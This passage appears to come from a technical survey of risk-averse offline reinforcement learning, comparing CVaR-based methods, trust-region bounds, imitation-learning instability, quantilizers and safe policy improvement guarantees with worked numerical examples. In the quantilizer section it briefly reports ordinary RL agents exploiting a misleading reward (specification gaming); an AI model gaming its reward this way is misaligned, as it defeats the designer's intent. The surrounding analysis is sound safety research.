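*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pessimism about actions outside the dataset as the field's dominant design principle. It connects this pessimism with the usual assumption that the learned policy is final and cannot correct its errors through further interaction. Rigter and colleagues' method, 1R2R, keeps the pessimism but drops the explicit constraint on the policy, so it has no reference policy, cap or imitation loss.

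The method first trains an ensemble of models that predict the next state and reward. It then simulates short runs of the current policy, starting from recorded states. At each step it draws several possible next states from the ensemble and continues from one that the critic rates among the worst. An ordinary actor-critic method learns from both the simulated and the recorded steps. As in the one-step example, disagreement among the models keeps the agent away from regions without data.

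Under the Gaussian assumptions described earlier, the 0.1-CVaR of the value of the next state is about

V − 1.755 × K × √(σ_A² + σ_E²),

where V is the value at the average prediction and K is how steeply the value changes with the next state. Take K = 1 and σ_A = 3. A familiar action with σ_E = 0 loses 5.3 points, and an unfamiliar one with σ_E = 4 loses 8.8. The unfamiliar action wins if its predicted value is more than 3.5 points higher. Risk aversion therefore puts a price on leaving the data but sets no limit, and the price is right only if the ensemble's disagreement is a fair measure of its ignorance.

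1R2R often did well. On a currency-exchange task, it had a 0.1-CVaR of 64, compared with 68 for CODAC and 0 for O-RAAC. The data for that task came from a random policy, which gives an agent tied to its reference very little to start from. On a simulated HIV treatment task, 1R2R scored 54 and O-RAAC 0.5. 1R2R did worse on the medium-expert robot data with random forces. With strong forces on Walker, it scored 11, while TD3+BC, a risk-neutral method with an imitation penalty, scored 60. Rigter and colleagues also tuned 1R2R by running it in the test environments, so its scores, like O-RAAC's, did not come from recorded data alone.

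When they removed the risk aversion, training diverged or performance fell on many datasets. They take this as proof that risk aversion is what keeps the agent near its data. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers a different explanation for such failures. Sims, Lu and colleagues replaced the learned model in these methods with the environment's true dynamics. This eliminated model error and therefore the uncertainty penalties, and the methods failed completely on most tasks.

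They trace the failure to the short simulated runs. Some states can be reached only on the last step of a run. The critic uses the values of these states as targets but never updates them, so errors there can grow without correction. In their experiments, the value estimates exploded even though the simulated rewards stayed below 10. Penalties for uncertainty had apparently been suppressing this problem by accident.

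Sims and colleagues demonstrated the collapse with penalties on the reward, which 1R2R does not use. But 1R2R also relies on short runs, and in a deterministic environment a perfect model would predict no spread in outcomes for it to avoid. It could then fail in the same way. This explanation fits the divergence that Rigter and colleagues saw without risk aversion as well as their own explanation does. A cap on the correction doesn't depend on uncertainty in this way, because Φ stays the same however accurate the model becomes.

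## Whether small deviations keep tail risk small

Capping the correction keeps an agent safe only if small changes in its actions have small effects.

1. In every state, the agent's action differs little from the one the reference would take.
2. The environment turns small differences in actions into small differences in later states.
3. Returns change smoothly with states and actions.
4. The agent's tail risk is therefore close to the reference's.

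"Differs little" can mean that the agent rarely takes a different action, or that it often does but the actions differ only slightly. If the agent rarely deviates, the environment hardly matters, because two policies that take the same actions have the same prospects. If it deviates often but slightly, as O-RAAC does, the argument also depends on the assumptions about the environment and the returns.

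### Rare deviations in a single decision

Fukazawa and colleagues prove a bound for an agent that rarely deviates. Fix a state, and suppose each action a earns a score X(a) between m and M. If p and q are the action distributions of two policies, their Proposition 4.3 states that

|CVaR under p − CVaR under q| ≤ ((M − m)/α) × TV(p, q).

The proof uses the adversary from the earlier description of CVaR. If w is the adversary's weight on each outcome, between 0 and 1/α and averaging 1, then

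α-CVaR(X) = min over w of E[wX].

The adversary minimizes the average by giving the maximum weight, 1/α, to the lowest scores. This uses up all the weight on the worst fraction α of the probability, so the result is the average score over that fraction.

We can draw one action from p and one from q together, so that they coincide as often as possible. The two distributions share all but TV(p, q) of their probability, so the actions differ with probability TV(p, q). The scores are equal when the actions coincide and at most M − m apart otherwise, so the average gap between the scores is at most (M − m) × TV(p, q). If we apply the weights that are worst for q's scores to p's scores instead, the weighted average rises by at most 1/α times the average gap, because no weight exceeds 1/α. The CVaR under p is no higher than this weighted average, and the same reasoning works with p and q swapped.

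In some of their experiments, Fukazawa and colleagues clip the critic's training targets to between −150 and 150, a range of 300. With α = 0.1 and a total variation distance of 0.01, CVaR can change by at most

(300/0.1) × 0.01 = 30.

This bound is the best possible without further assumptions. Suppose the reference always scores 150, and the agent does too, except that it scores −150 on 1% of decisions. Those decisions make up one tenth of the agent's worst 10%, so its 0.1-CVaR is 0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × (−150) = 120, which is exactly 30 lower than the reference's, while its mean is only 3 lower.

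Two scores in this range can differ by at most 300, so the bound adds no information once the distance reaches α. The KL divergence version is weaker because it relies on Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), and it stops being informative at a KL divergence of 2α², or 0.02. Slowing from 1.2 to 1.0 with noise of 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 2, a hundred times that threshold. Fukazawa and colleagues take the factor 1/α as a reason to penalise departures from the behaviour policy when optimising CVaR. That is sensible, but the guarantee covers only policies that are almost indistinguishable from the behaviour policy. It also covers only the clipped score, so it doesn't limit how far the unclipped score can fall below −150.

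### Rare deviations over a whole episode

The proposition assumes that the action alone determines the score. The proof also works when the score depends on chance as well, provided each action has the same distribution of outcomes under both policies. This condition can fail in a task with many steps, because the policies may differ again at later steps.

The remedy is to compare whole episodes. Run the agent and the reference side by side with the same chance events. While they take the same actions, they stay in the same states. If their action distributions are at most ε apart in every state, the probability that they have separated by the end of H steps is at most Hε. The same proof then gives

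change in CVaR ≤ (range/α) × Hε,

where the range is that of the whole episode's return. Take a range of 300, α = 0.1 and H = 500. Even a per-step distance of 0.0001 allows a change of 3,000 × 0.05 = 150, half the range, and at 0.0002 the bound is empty. If it is each step's reward that has a fixed range, the range of the return grows with H as well, and the bound grows with H².

Shifting one action component with Gaussian noise σ by a small amount Δ moves its distribution a total variation distance of about 0.4Δ/σ. At σ = 0.1, a distance of 0.0001 corresponds to a shift of 0.000025. The smallest Φ that worked well for O-RAAC was 0.05, which is 2,000 times larger, so the bound can't explain O-RAAC's good results. The bound is also very pessimistic, because it treats every deviation as if it could worsen the outcome by the full range.

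### Trust regions

Bounds on the mean return are less severe. They underlie trust-region methods, which improve a policy through many updates and limit the size of each. The approach goes back to work by Kakade and Langford in 2002, and TRPO, an algorithm that Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, made it popular. The main quantity is the advantage A(s, a), which is how much more an action is worth than the old policy's average in that state. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, proves that the average returns J of an old policy π and a new policy π′ satisfy

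J(π′) − J(π) ≥ (1/(1 − γ)) × E[A(s, a) − (2γC/(1 − γ)) × TV(π′, π)].

The average is over the states the old policy visits and the actions the new policy takes there. C is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average advantage in any state. The first term is the gain predicted from the old policy's data, and the second accounts for the new policy visiting different states from the old one.

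The old policy's average advantage over its own actions is zero, so C also shrinks as the policies get closer. Halving the distance halves the possible gain but cuts the penalty to a quarter. Suppose γ = 0.99, no advantage exceeds 1 in size, and the policies are 0.01 apart in every state. The predicted gain is at most 2, but the penalty can be nearly 4, so the bound can't guarantee an improvement. At a distance of 0.001, the gain is at most 0.2 and the penalty at most 0.04. A small enough step in a good direction is therefore guaranteed to raise the mean.

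Earlier versions of the bound used the largest distance in any state, which nobody can measure in a large environment. Achiam's version uses the average over states the old policy visits, which can be estimated from samples. TRPO replaces the penalty with a cap on the average KL divergence. Achiam shows that an update within this cap can still lower the average return, by an amount that depends on the cap. TRPO also centres each trust region on the latest policy, so many small updates can lead far from the starting point, whereas O-RAAC's cap stays centred on the same imitation.

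Tail risk needs its own bound, and Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, derive one for an agent that must keep the CVaR of its total cost below a limit. They assume the cost is Gaussian, in which case its 0.1-CVaR is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. They bound how much the cost's mean and mean square can differ between two policies, then combine these bounds. The new policy's CVaR is at most an estimate from the old policy's data plus a term proportional to the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state.

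The algorithm leaves out the distance term, which would make the updates very small, and limits the average KL divergence instead. This makes it an approximation without a guarantee, but the agents satisfied their limits in all the experiments, including navigation with a real wheeled robot.

The Gaussian assumption can understate tail risk. The vehicle that drives at 1.2 incurs a penalty of 300 with probability 0.05, so the penalty per trip has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of about 65. The Gaussian formula gives a 0.1-CVaR of 130, while the true value is 150. For the worst 1% of trips, the formula gives an average penalty of 189 instead of the true 300.

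A follow-up by Kim and Oh (2022), *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, lets the agent learn from older data. Its error term contains the product of two distances, one from the behaviour policy to the new policy and one from the old policy to the new. If both are 0.1, the product is 0.01. Kim and Oh keep the Gaussian assumption and again leave the error term out of the algorithm. They note that the term grows when actions change the state a lot, and suggest shorter time steps as a remedy.

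All these bounds compare a new policy with an old one, and a region around a safe policy can still contain unsafe ones. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) reshapes the region to exclude them by adding a term to the KL divergence that goes to infinity as a policy's expected cost approaches its limit. If the starting policy is safe and the agent knows the costs exactly, every policy in the region is safe. In practice the agent has to estimate the costs, so the algorithm also has a recovery step for policies that break the limit. However, the limit applies to the expected cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still have high tail risk.

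*Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) lists a CVaR inequality for KL-limited updates among its guarantees for a trading agent. A separate filter changes each trade as little as needed to satisfy a set of hard rules, so the agent does not rely on the KL limit alone.

### Small deviations at every step

O-RAAC changes nearly every action, so it needs an argument based on distance. Run the agent and the reference side by side again, with the same chance events and the same random codes for the imitation. Suppose that while the reference is in control, one step multiplies the gap between any two states by at most L. Suppose also that a correction within the cap moves the next state by at most c. The gap e between the agent's state and the reference's then satisfies

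eₜ₊₁ ≤ L × eₜ + c.

The gap starts at zero, so after t steps it is at most

c × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹).

The table gives this limit as a multiple of c, the effect of a single correction.

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 50 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | No limit |

With L = 0.9, old deviations fade as new ones arrive, and the gap never exceeds 10 times the effect of one correction. With L = 1.1, the first deviation alone grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. Real gaps may be much smaller, because corrections in opposite directions partly cancel and a robot that has fallen over can't fall further. But for L above 1, a cap on each correction doesn't usefully limit where the agent ends up in a long episode.

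When L is below 1 and rewards are smooth, the safety argument works well. Suppose c = 0.01, L = 0.9, and the reward depends only on the state and changes by at most twice as much as the state. The states then never differ by more than 0.1, the rewards by more than 0.2, or the returns of a 100-step episode by more than 20. Since every episode's return falls by at most 20, every weighted average of returns does too, including the worst one, and so the 0.1-CVaR also falls by at most 20. This bound doesn't include the factor 1/α that weakened the one for rare deviations.

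This derivation uses only the size of the correction, so it holds even if the critic is wrong and every correction points in the worst direction. Designers hope for this protection when they cap the correction. The derivation does require the reference policy itself to bring the system back after a disturbance, as a good driver returns to the middle of the lane.

### Cliffs

Many dangers increase abruptly at a threshold. In the speed example, a vehicle at 1.0 has a 0.1-CVaR of 100. At 1.01 it risks the full penalty, and its 0.1-CVaR is 101 − 150 = −49. Increasing the speed by 0.01 thus lowers the CVaR by 149, and increasing it by only 0.0001 would lower it by almost 150. Limiting the size of the correction can't make that drop small unless the limit is zero. The simulated robots also face sudden drops at the speeds and tilts where penalties begin or an episode ends.

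A cap still helps if the reference stays far enough from the edge. When the gap can't exceed 10c and the reference always stays more than 10c from the edge, the agent never reaches the edge. A designer who knows where the edge is and how the system responds could check this condition. The condition fails for the driver at exactly 1.0, who is safe but has no margin.

Random noise smooths the jump in risk at a cliff's edge, but the risk still rises steeply near it. For example, an agent might walk along a cliff in wind that makes its distance from the edge Gaussian, with a mean of 0.3 metres and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. A fall carries a penalty of 1,000.

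| Change in path | Probability of a fall | 0.1-CVaR of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13% | 13.5 |
| 0.1 m toward the edge | 2.3% | 228 |
| 0.1 m away from the edge | 0.003% | 0.3 |

The same small shift multiplies the risk by 17 in one direction and divides it by 43 in the other. A small correction can therefore make an agent near a cliff much safer, but only if the critic's direction is correct.

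### Imitation with continuous actions

The factor L describes the system under the reference's control, and the reference is usually a learned imitation. A person may keep a system stable even if a policy trained to imitate them does not. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies systems in which the effects of any disturbance die out exponentially, both without control and under the expert's control, which corresponds roughly to L below 1.

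Small errors can provably grow exponentially. In some systems, every smooth, deterministic policy that imitates an expert makes larger errors in use than the lowest error achievable on the expert's own data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Adding noise that is the same in every state doesn't help. The result covers every method that learns only from fixed expert data, including offline reinforcement learning.

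The proof constructs two possible systems, each with an expert that stabilises it but would destabilise the other. The learner can't tell from the data which system is real. Doing nothing would be stable in both but a poor imitation of either expert. An imitation that matches the data well therefore destabilises one of the systems, and small errors grow there.

This doesn't contradict the tenfold limit for L = 0.9, which assumes that the actions are close in every state the agent might reach. An imitation is close to the expert only in the states the expert visited. O-RAAC's cap holds in every state, but it limits the distance to the imitation, not to the person who produced the data. If the imitation makes the system unstable, the cap keeps the agent close to an unstable policy.

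Earlier theorems about imitation were more optimistic. They show that for discrete actions, such as chess moves, errors grow at most polynomially with the length of the task if the learner closely matches the expert in total variation or a similar measure. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that such a close match is not feasible when a deterministic expert chooses from a continuum of actions, because even a tiny error can make the total variation distance 1.

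More complex policies can avoid this lower bound, including diffusion models and policies that use action chunking (predicting several actions at once and carrying them out without observing the state in between). Plain imitation also works if the expert's data are spread widely enough. But if the system may be unstable without control, in some cases no method that learns only from expert recordings can avoid exponential growth.

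In a simulation of one of the paper's difficult systems, plain imitation with a squared-error loss accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy did better, and using chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Taking random actions or no action led to larger errors at first but smaller errors in the end than any learned policy, because the system recovered on its own.

These results describe the worst case, so they don't show that any particular imitation is unstable. O-RAAC's VAE also falls outside the strictest theorem because its randomness can vary from state to state. For smooth random policies in general, Simchowitz and colleagues prove the weaker result that the errors either grow exponentially or shrink at a strictly slower rate than the errors on the expert's data. UDAC's diffusion model may have an advantage here that is unrelated to mixed data.

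### Likelihood ratios and quantilizers

Another way to keep the agent close to the reference is to require that no course of events be more than k times as likely under the agent as under the reference. A disaster is a set of courses of events, so no disaster can be more than k times as likely either. If the reference causes a disaster in one in 10,000 episodes and k = 10, the agent does so in at most one in 1,000. This bound holds even where a small change in action makes the outcome much worse, and the designer doesn't have to know what the disaster is.

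Jessica Taylor's 2016 quantilizer is built around this guarantee. It ranks the actions that the reference might choose by estimated value, then picks at random from the top fraction q of the reference's probability. With q = 0.1, an action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as before, and all others become impossible or nearly so. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) proves that quantilization makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference.

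For any cost that is never negative, the agent's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the reference policy's. According to *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep expected cost within this limit.

A limit on the ratio also limits CVaR. The adversary in the definition of α-CVaR can multiply the agent's probabilities by up to 1/α, and the agent has already multiplied the reference's by up to k. The combined factor is at most k/α, so

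agent's α-CVaR ≥ reference's (α/k)-CVaR.

With α = 0.1 and k = 10, the agent's average outcome over its worst tenth of episodes is guaranteed to be no worse than the reference's average over its worst hundredth. This is reassuring only if the reference's worst hundredth is acceptable, and a designer needs a lot of data to check this.

The guarantee weakens quickly when the agent quantilizes each step separately, because the ratios multiply. If every action can become k times as likely, a sequence of H actions can become kᴴ times as likely. With k = 10, this factor reaches ten billion after ten steps. Even with k = 1.01, it is about 145 after 500 steps. Keeping it below 10 over 500 steps requires k to be below about 1.0046. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where the ratios can multiply in this way.

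An agent can avoid the multiplication by ranking complete policies or plans and choosing one for the whole episode, so that the factor k applies only once. Carey also treats complete policies as the actions when applying the theory to tasks with many steps. If the harm adds up state by state, a weaker condition is enough, namely that the agent spends at most k times as much of its time in any state as the reference does. The expected harm is then at most k times the reference's.

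A bounded correction has no such guarantee. If the reference always drives at 1.2 and the agent at 1.0, the agent takes an action that the reference never takes, and the ratio is infinite. Carey proves that if an agent gives any probability to such an action, its possible loss has no limit. The same problem affects every method that picks a single best action from a continuum, even if its objective includes an imitation term, because a smooth reference gives each exact action a probability of zero.

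Adding Gaussian noise to both policies doesn't solve the problem. With a standard deviation of 0.1, shifting the mean speed from 1.2 to 1.0 makes speeds near 1.0 about 7 times as likely, speeds near 0.8 about 400 times and speeds near 0.6 about 22,000 times. The ratio keeps growing as the speed falls. With heavier-tailed noise, such as Laplace noise, the ratio for a fixed shift is bounded, but with a scale of 0.1 and a shift of 0.25, the bound is already 12 at each step.

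The quantilizer's guarantee requires it to choose only actions that the reference sometimes takes. It can slow down to 1.0 only if the reference sometimes drives at 1.0, and it can make that speed at most k times as likely. In Carey's experiments, agents learned from human demonstrations and a misleading reward in three simulated tasks. Quantilizers did better than ordinary reinforcement learning agents in all three, because the ordinary agents exploited the misleading reward. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two of the tasks, but in the third, which involved a hopping robot, the most selective quantilizer clearly beat imitation. These quantilizers were approximations trained on samples, so the theoretical limit did not strictly apply to them.

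### The shifts that CVaR covers

Armengol Urpí and colleagues also claim, for O-RAAC, that a risk-averse objective guarantees robustness to "particular distribution shifts". The claim rests on the worst-case form of CVaR, in which α-CVaR is the lowest average return that any permitted reweighting can produce. Raising a policy's α-CVaR therefore raises the lowest average return it can have after such a reweighting.

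For α = 0.1, the floor holds under any shift that makes no course of events more than ten times as likely. It covers a rise in the risk of a fine on a single trip from 0.05 to 0.5, but not a road closure that was impossible during training, because an event with zero probability must stay at zero to remain within the tenfold limit.

The factor of ten applies to the whole episode, so the floor allows for a much smaller increase in the probability of a risk that recurs. Consider a simulated Walker that spends all 500 steps of an episode in its risky range, with a 0.1 probability of a penalty at each step. It receives 50 penalties on average and about 62 in the worst tenth of episodes. The average would rise to 62 if the probability per step rose to 0.124. The floor therefore allows for an increase of about a quarter in a persistent risk, compared with a tenfold increase in a risk that arises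 once. At a probability of 0.15, the robot would receive 75 penalties on average, and its return would fall below the floor.

The reweighting also starts from the agent's own distribution of outcomes, not the reference's. It covers changes in the environment's randomness while the agent's policy stays the same, but not the shift that offline learning creates when the agent takes actions that are rare in the data. For those actions, the critic's estimate of the distribution may be wrong, and an adversary that only reweights the estimate can't add disasters missing from it.

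Armengol Urpí and colleagues support the claim with O-RAAC's good average returns, which they attribute to robustness under the natural shift between the recorded behaviour and the agent's. These averages are weak evidence for robustness, because avoiding frequent penalties and early falls raises a cautious agent's mean return even without robustness. The random penalties also followed the same rules in the data and the tests. A direct test would train the agents with one penalty probability and score them with another.

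## Guarantees of doing no worse than the reference

Bounds based only on closeness to the reference do not depend on how much data has been recorded. Methods for safe policy improvement use the recorded data, and let an agent depart from the reference only where there is enough of it to show that the departure is unlikely to lower the mean return by much.

### The definition

Write J(π) for the mean return of a policy π in the real environment. A method achieves safe policy improvement if

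P( J(new policy) ≥ J(reference) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The margin ζ is the loss the designer will tolerate, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. With ζ = 2 and δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the new policy's mean return is more than 2 points below the reference's. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses the same definition. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, despite the name "safe policy improvement", a positive ζ does not guarantee an improvement.

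Papers differ on what the 5% refers to. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) applies it to uncertainty about the environment, given a fixed record. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) applies it to all the records the reference might have produced in a fixed environment. Both assume finitely many states and actions, rewards with a known limit, and data collected by the reference. The designer must also know the reference's action probabilities.

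The simplest method estimates the environment from frequencies in the record and picks the best policy for that estimate. This is safe if every state-action pair has enough visits. But *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) notes that at least one pair almost always has no visits, even on very small tasks.

### Copying the reference where data are thin

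Laroche and colleagues' method, SPIBB, works around these gaps. The designer sets a threshold N, and the algorithm does the following.

1. Count the visits to each state-action pair, and estimate the environment from the frequencies.
2. Mark every pair with fewer than N visits as uncertain.
3. For each uncertain pair, copy the reference's probability of taking that action.
4. In each state, give the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.
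5. Recompute the values under the new policy, and repeat step 4 until nothing changes.

Suppose the reference drives at 1.0 on 80% of trips and at 1.2 on the other 20%, and N is 200. If the record holds 400 trips at 1.0 and 100 at 1.2, the faster speed is uncertain and keeps its 20%. The remaining 80% goes to 1.0, so the policy doesn't change. If the record holds 800 trips at 1.0 and 200 at 1.2, SPIBB can choose freely between the two speeds. If 10 of the 200 fast trips incurred the penalty, the estimated means are 100 for 1.0 and 105 for 1.2, so SPIBB always drives at 1.2.

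Laroche and colleagues prove that SPIBB satisfies the definition with

ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)) − predicted gain.

V is the largest possible size of a return, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The square-root term allows for errors in the estimated environment. It halves when N quadruples. It grows with the length of the task through 1/(1 − γ), and roughly with the square root of the number of states. The predicted gain is the improvement over the reference in the estimated environment. If this gain exceeds the square-root term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

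In the example, returns run from −180 to 120, so V is 150 after we center them on zero. With one state, two actions, γ = 0, δ = 0.05 and N = 200, the allowance for errors is 600 × √(0.01 × ln 160) ≈ 135. The reference has a mean of 101 and the new policy has a mean of 105, so the predicted gain is 4 and ζ is about 131. To guarantee any improvement, SPIBB would need about 228,000 trips at each speed. The theorem is very cautious here, since the ordinary standard error of the mean at 1.2 is only about 4.6 points after 200 trips.

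SPIBB's restriction loosens as data accumulate, and SPIBB can choose any policy once every state-action pair has enough visits. O-RAAC's Φ stays fixed however much data there is, so with Φ = 0.1 it can't slow from 1.2 to 1.0 even if the data include a million trips at 1.0, but it can speed up to 1.3 even if nobody has driven that fast. However, SPIBB treats actions as unrelated labels, so a trip at 1.19 doesn't count toward 1.2. With continuous speeds, almost every count would be zero or one.

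Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a five-by-five grid. In each of 100,000 runs, they generated a record, trained a policy on it and computed the policy's true mean return. Unconstrained training often produced catastrophic policies, because some state-action pairs appeared only once or twice in the record and their estimates were badly wrong. Even the worst 1% of SPIBB's policies did about as well as the reference or better, except when the threshold was low and the record had only 10 episodes.

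The theorem doesn't explain this success. At N = 20, one of the higher thresholds tested, its allowance for errors is about 128 (with δ = 0.05), on a task where no return can exceed 1. A variant that may also lower the probability of rarely recorded actions did even better in most tests, although it has no guarantee.

### A softer limit and its flaw

SPIBB either frees an action completely or not at all. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, instead give each state a budget ε for changes:

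Σ e(s, a) × |π(a | s) − reference(a | s)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over actions and e(s, a) is an error estimate that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. Large changes are affordable where data are plentiful, and small ones are possible almost anywhere.

For the 800 and 200 trips from before, the error estimates are about 0.10 and 0.21. Moving a share m of trips from one speed to the other uses 0.31m of the limit ε, so with ε = 0.1 the agent can raise the share at 1.2 from 20% to about 52%. With only 80 and 20 trips, it can raise it to about 30%. One of Nadjahi and colleagues' theorems limits the loss in mean return to εV/(1 − γ), which is 15 points here.

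This theorem requires the new policy to look at least as good as the reference in every state, judged by the reference's own values. Scholl and colleagues found that the algorithms don't enforce this over repeated rounds of improvement. Nadjahi and colleagues have another theorem that doesn't need this condition, but it assumes that uncertainty grows on average by a factor of less than 1/γ from one step to the next.

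A simple counterexample refutes that assumption. Suppose one state leads to n end states with equal probability. Each end state gets on average 1/n of the visits, so the average error estimate there is at least √n times as large as at the start. With two end states, the assumption fails whenever γ is above about 0.71. In randomly generated environments, Scholl and colleagues found no case where it held with γ above 0.6.

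Their repaired algorithm checks that the new policy looks no worse than the reference, using averages of recorded returns instead of values from the estimated environment. They prove that the loss is then at most εG/(1 − γ) with probability 1 − δ, where G bounds the size of any return. The proof requires the returns in each average to be independent.

They also measured how much data a useful guarantee needs. In their task, a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall without going over. The task has 25 states and 5 actions, the reference scores 29.5, and they wanted a guarantee of losing at most 8 points. For that guarantee, SPIBB would need a threshold of about 1.8 million visits per state-action pair. The repaired algorithm satisfied the guarantee with any amount of data, but with 5,000 recorded steps its policy barely differed from the reference. With a million steps and a sharper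 error estimate, the worst 1% of trained policies averaged 35.4. No policy in 10,000 runs lost more than its guarantee allowed, which suggests that the bounds are looser than they need to be.

More recently, *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* used the Beta distribution to derive a tighter bound on ζ for SPIBB, which it describes as the best known. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* says that a guarantee on every state-action pair still needs a substantial amount of data.

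### When the reference is itself an estimate

O-RAAC usually starts from an imitation, so its designer doesn't know the reference's true action probabilities. Simão and colleagues study this situation for SPIBB. They estimate the probabilities from the frequencies of recorded actions and compare the new policy with the true reference. Their theorem adds

(2R/(1 − γ)) × √((3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′))/(2M))

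to the margin and 2δ′ to the probability of failure, where R is the largest reward and M is the number of recorded episodes. On the five-by-five grid with δ′ = 0.01, the addition is about 16 after 1,000 episodes. It takes about 25 million episodes to bring it down to 0.1.

The proof treats the estimated reference as if it had produced the data, because it fits the data better than the true reference does. This step is informal, so the theorem is less rigorously supported than SPIBB's. In experiments, estimating the reference reduced performance only slightly.

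### BCQ's guarantee

Fujimoto and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for a simple version of BCQ. The guarantee has no margin and no chance of failure, but it requires a deterministic environment with finitely many states and actions. The record must also be coherent, meaning that if a recorded step leads to a state, the record also contains a step from that state, unless the episode ends there. A record made up of complete episodes is always coherent.

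The algorithm is ordinary Q-learning, except that the maximum in the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is only over actions recorded in s′. It converges to the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy, and it can do better by combining the good parts of different episodes.

This guarantee fails when outcomes are random, because one observation no longer shows everything an action can lead to. A single recorded trip at 1.2 has a 95% chance of showing a return of 120 and no penalty, and the algorithm would then choose 1.2 over a certain return of 100.

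The neural version of BCQ loses the guarantee even without randomness. Continuous states hardly ever repeat exactly, so a generative model estimates which actions the data support. The correction then shifts those actions by up to Φ, usually to values that are not in the data. The convergence proof no longer applies either, because the critic is a network that generalises between states. Fujimoto and colleagues describe the neural algorithm as inspired by the simple one, and the evidence that it matches its behaviour policy comes from experiments.

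If the policy and the environment are both deterministic, the simple guarantee also covers the tail, because the return from a given starting state is always the same. But then that return has no variation for a risk-averse objective to reduce.

### Testing a finished policy

A designer can also train a policy by any method and adopt it only if it passes a statistical test. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) does this with an algorithm that learns where the evidence is too weak to choose, uses the reference's decision in those cases, and uses separate data to compute a lower confidence bound on the improvement. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies a similar rule to language models that generate N candidate answers and return the best-scoring one. The rule keeps N = 1, which is the reference policy, unless the lower bound on the mean improvement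 is positive for some larger N. The no-harm guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds exactly only in the limit of unlimited data.

This approach seems to suit O-RAAC, because the test doesn't depend on how the policy was trained. But the new policy's return is hard to estimate from old data. The usual method, importance sampling, weights each recorded episode by how much more likely it is under the new policy. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the amount of data this requires can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If a correction moves every action to a value the reference never chooses, every recorded episode gets zero weight.

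### A higher mean can hide a worse tail

The most serious objection to these guarantees is that they concern the mean. In the speed example, switching from 1.0 to 1.2 raises the mean by 5 points but lowers the 0.1-CVaR by 130. With 1,000 recorded trips at 1.2 and an average of 105, a 95% lower bound on the mean is about 101.6, so the change would pass a test on the mean, and more data would only strengthen that result.

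SPIBB makes the same mistake in the two-speed example. The reference incurs the penalty on 1% of trips, so its 0.1-CVaR is (0.01 × (−180) + 0.09 × 100)/0.1 = 72. SPIBB's move to 1.2 raises the mean from 101 to 105 but lowers the 0.1-CVaR from 72 to −30.

Laroche and colleagues and Scholl and colleagues both compute CVaR over training runs. Their 1%-CVaR is the average of the mean returns of the worst 1% of trained policies. It measures how badly training can go with an unlucky record, not how bad a trained policy's worst episodes are.

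One remedy is to test other outcomes. The method in *SNPL* (2025) adopts a new policy only if lower confidence bounds show that it also meets requirements on "guardrail" outcomes, and otherwise returns the reference. A guardrail on the share of trips with a penalty would reject the change from 1.0 to 1.2, but the designer has to know in advance which harms to measure.

Another remedy is to have SPIBB minimise the expected shortfall below a threshold, which Bäuerle and Ott's formula uses to express CVaR, instead of maximising the mean return. For the two-speed reference, the best threshold is 100. The expected shortfall is then 0 at a speed of 1.0 and 0.05 × 280 = 14 at 1.2, so this version of SPIBB would choose 1.0. If it guarantees that the expected shortfall rises by at most ζ, the CVaR falls by at most ζ/α. With α = 0.1, this margin is ten times ζ, and reducing it to ζ takes about a hundred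 times as much data.

### Guarantees for CVaR from fixed data

Two works from 2026 prove guarantees for risk measures directly. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) studies problems with one decision per episode. The agent sees a context, such as a patient's history, and picks one of finitely many actions. The designer knows the probability of each recorded action, and rewards lie in a known range.

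For each candidate policy, the method estimates the whole distribution of rewards by importance sampling. Where the behaviour policy never takes the candidate's action, the basic version assumes the worst possible reward. The method computes the risk measure from the estimated distribution, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and picks the policy with the highest result. With n recorded decisions, the chosen policy falls short of the best candidate by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. This rate requires the behaviour policy to take the best candidate's actions often enough, but it need not cover the other candidates.

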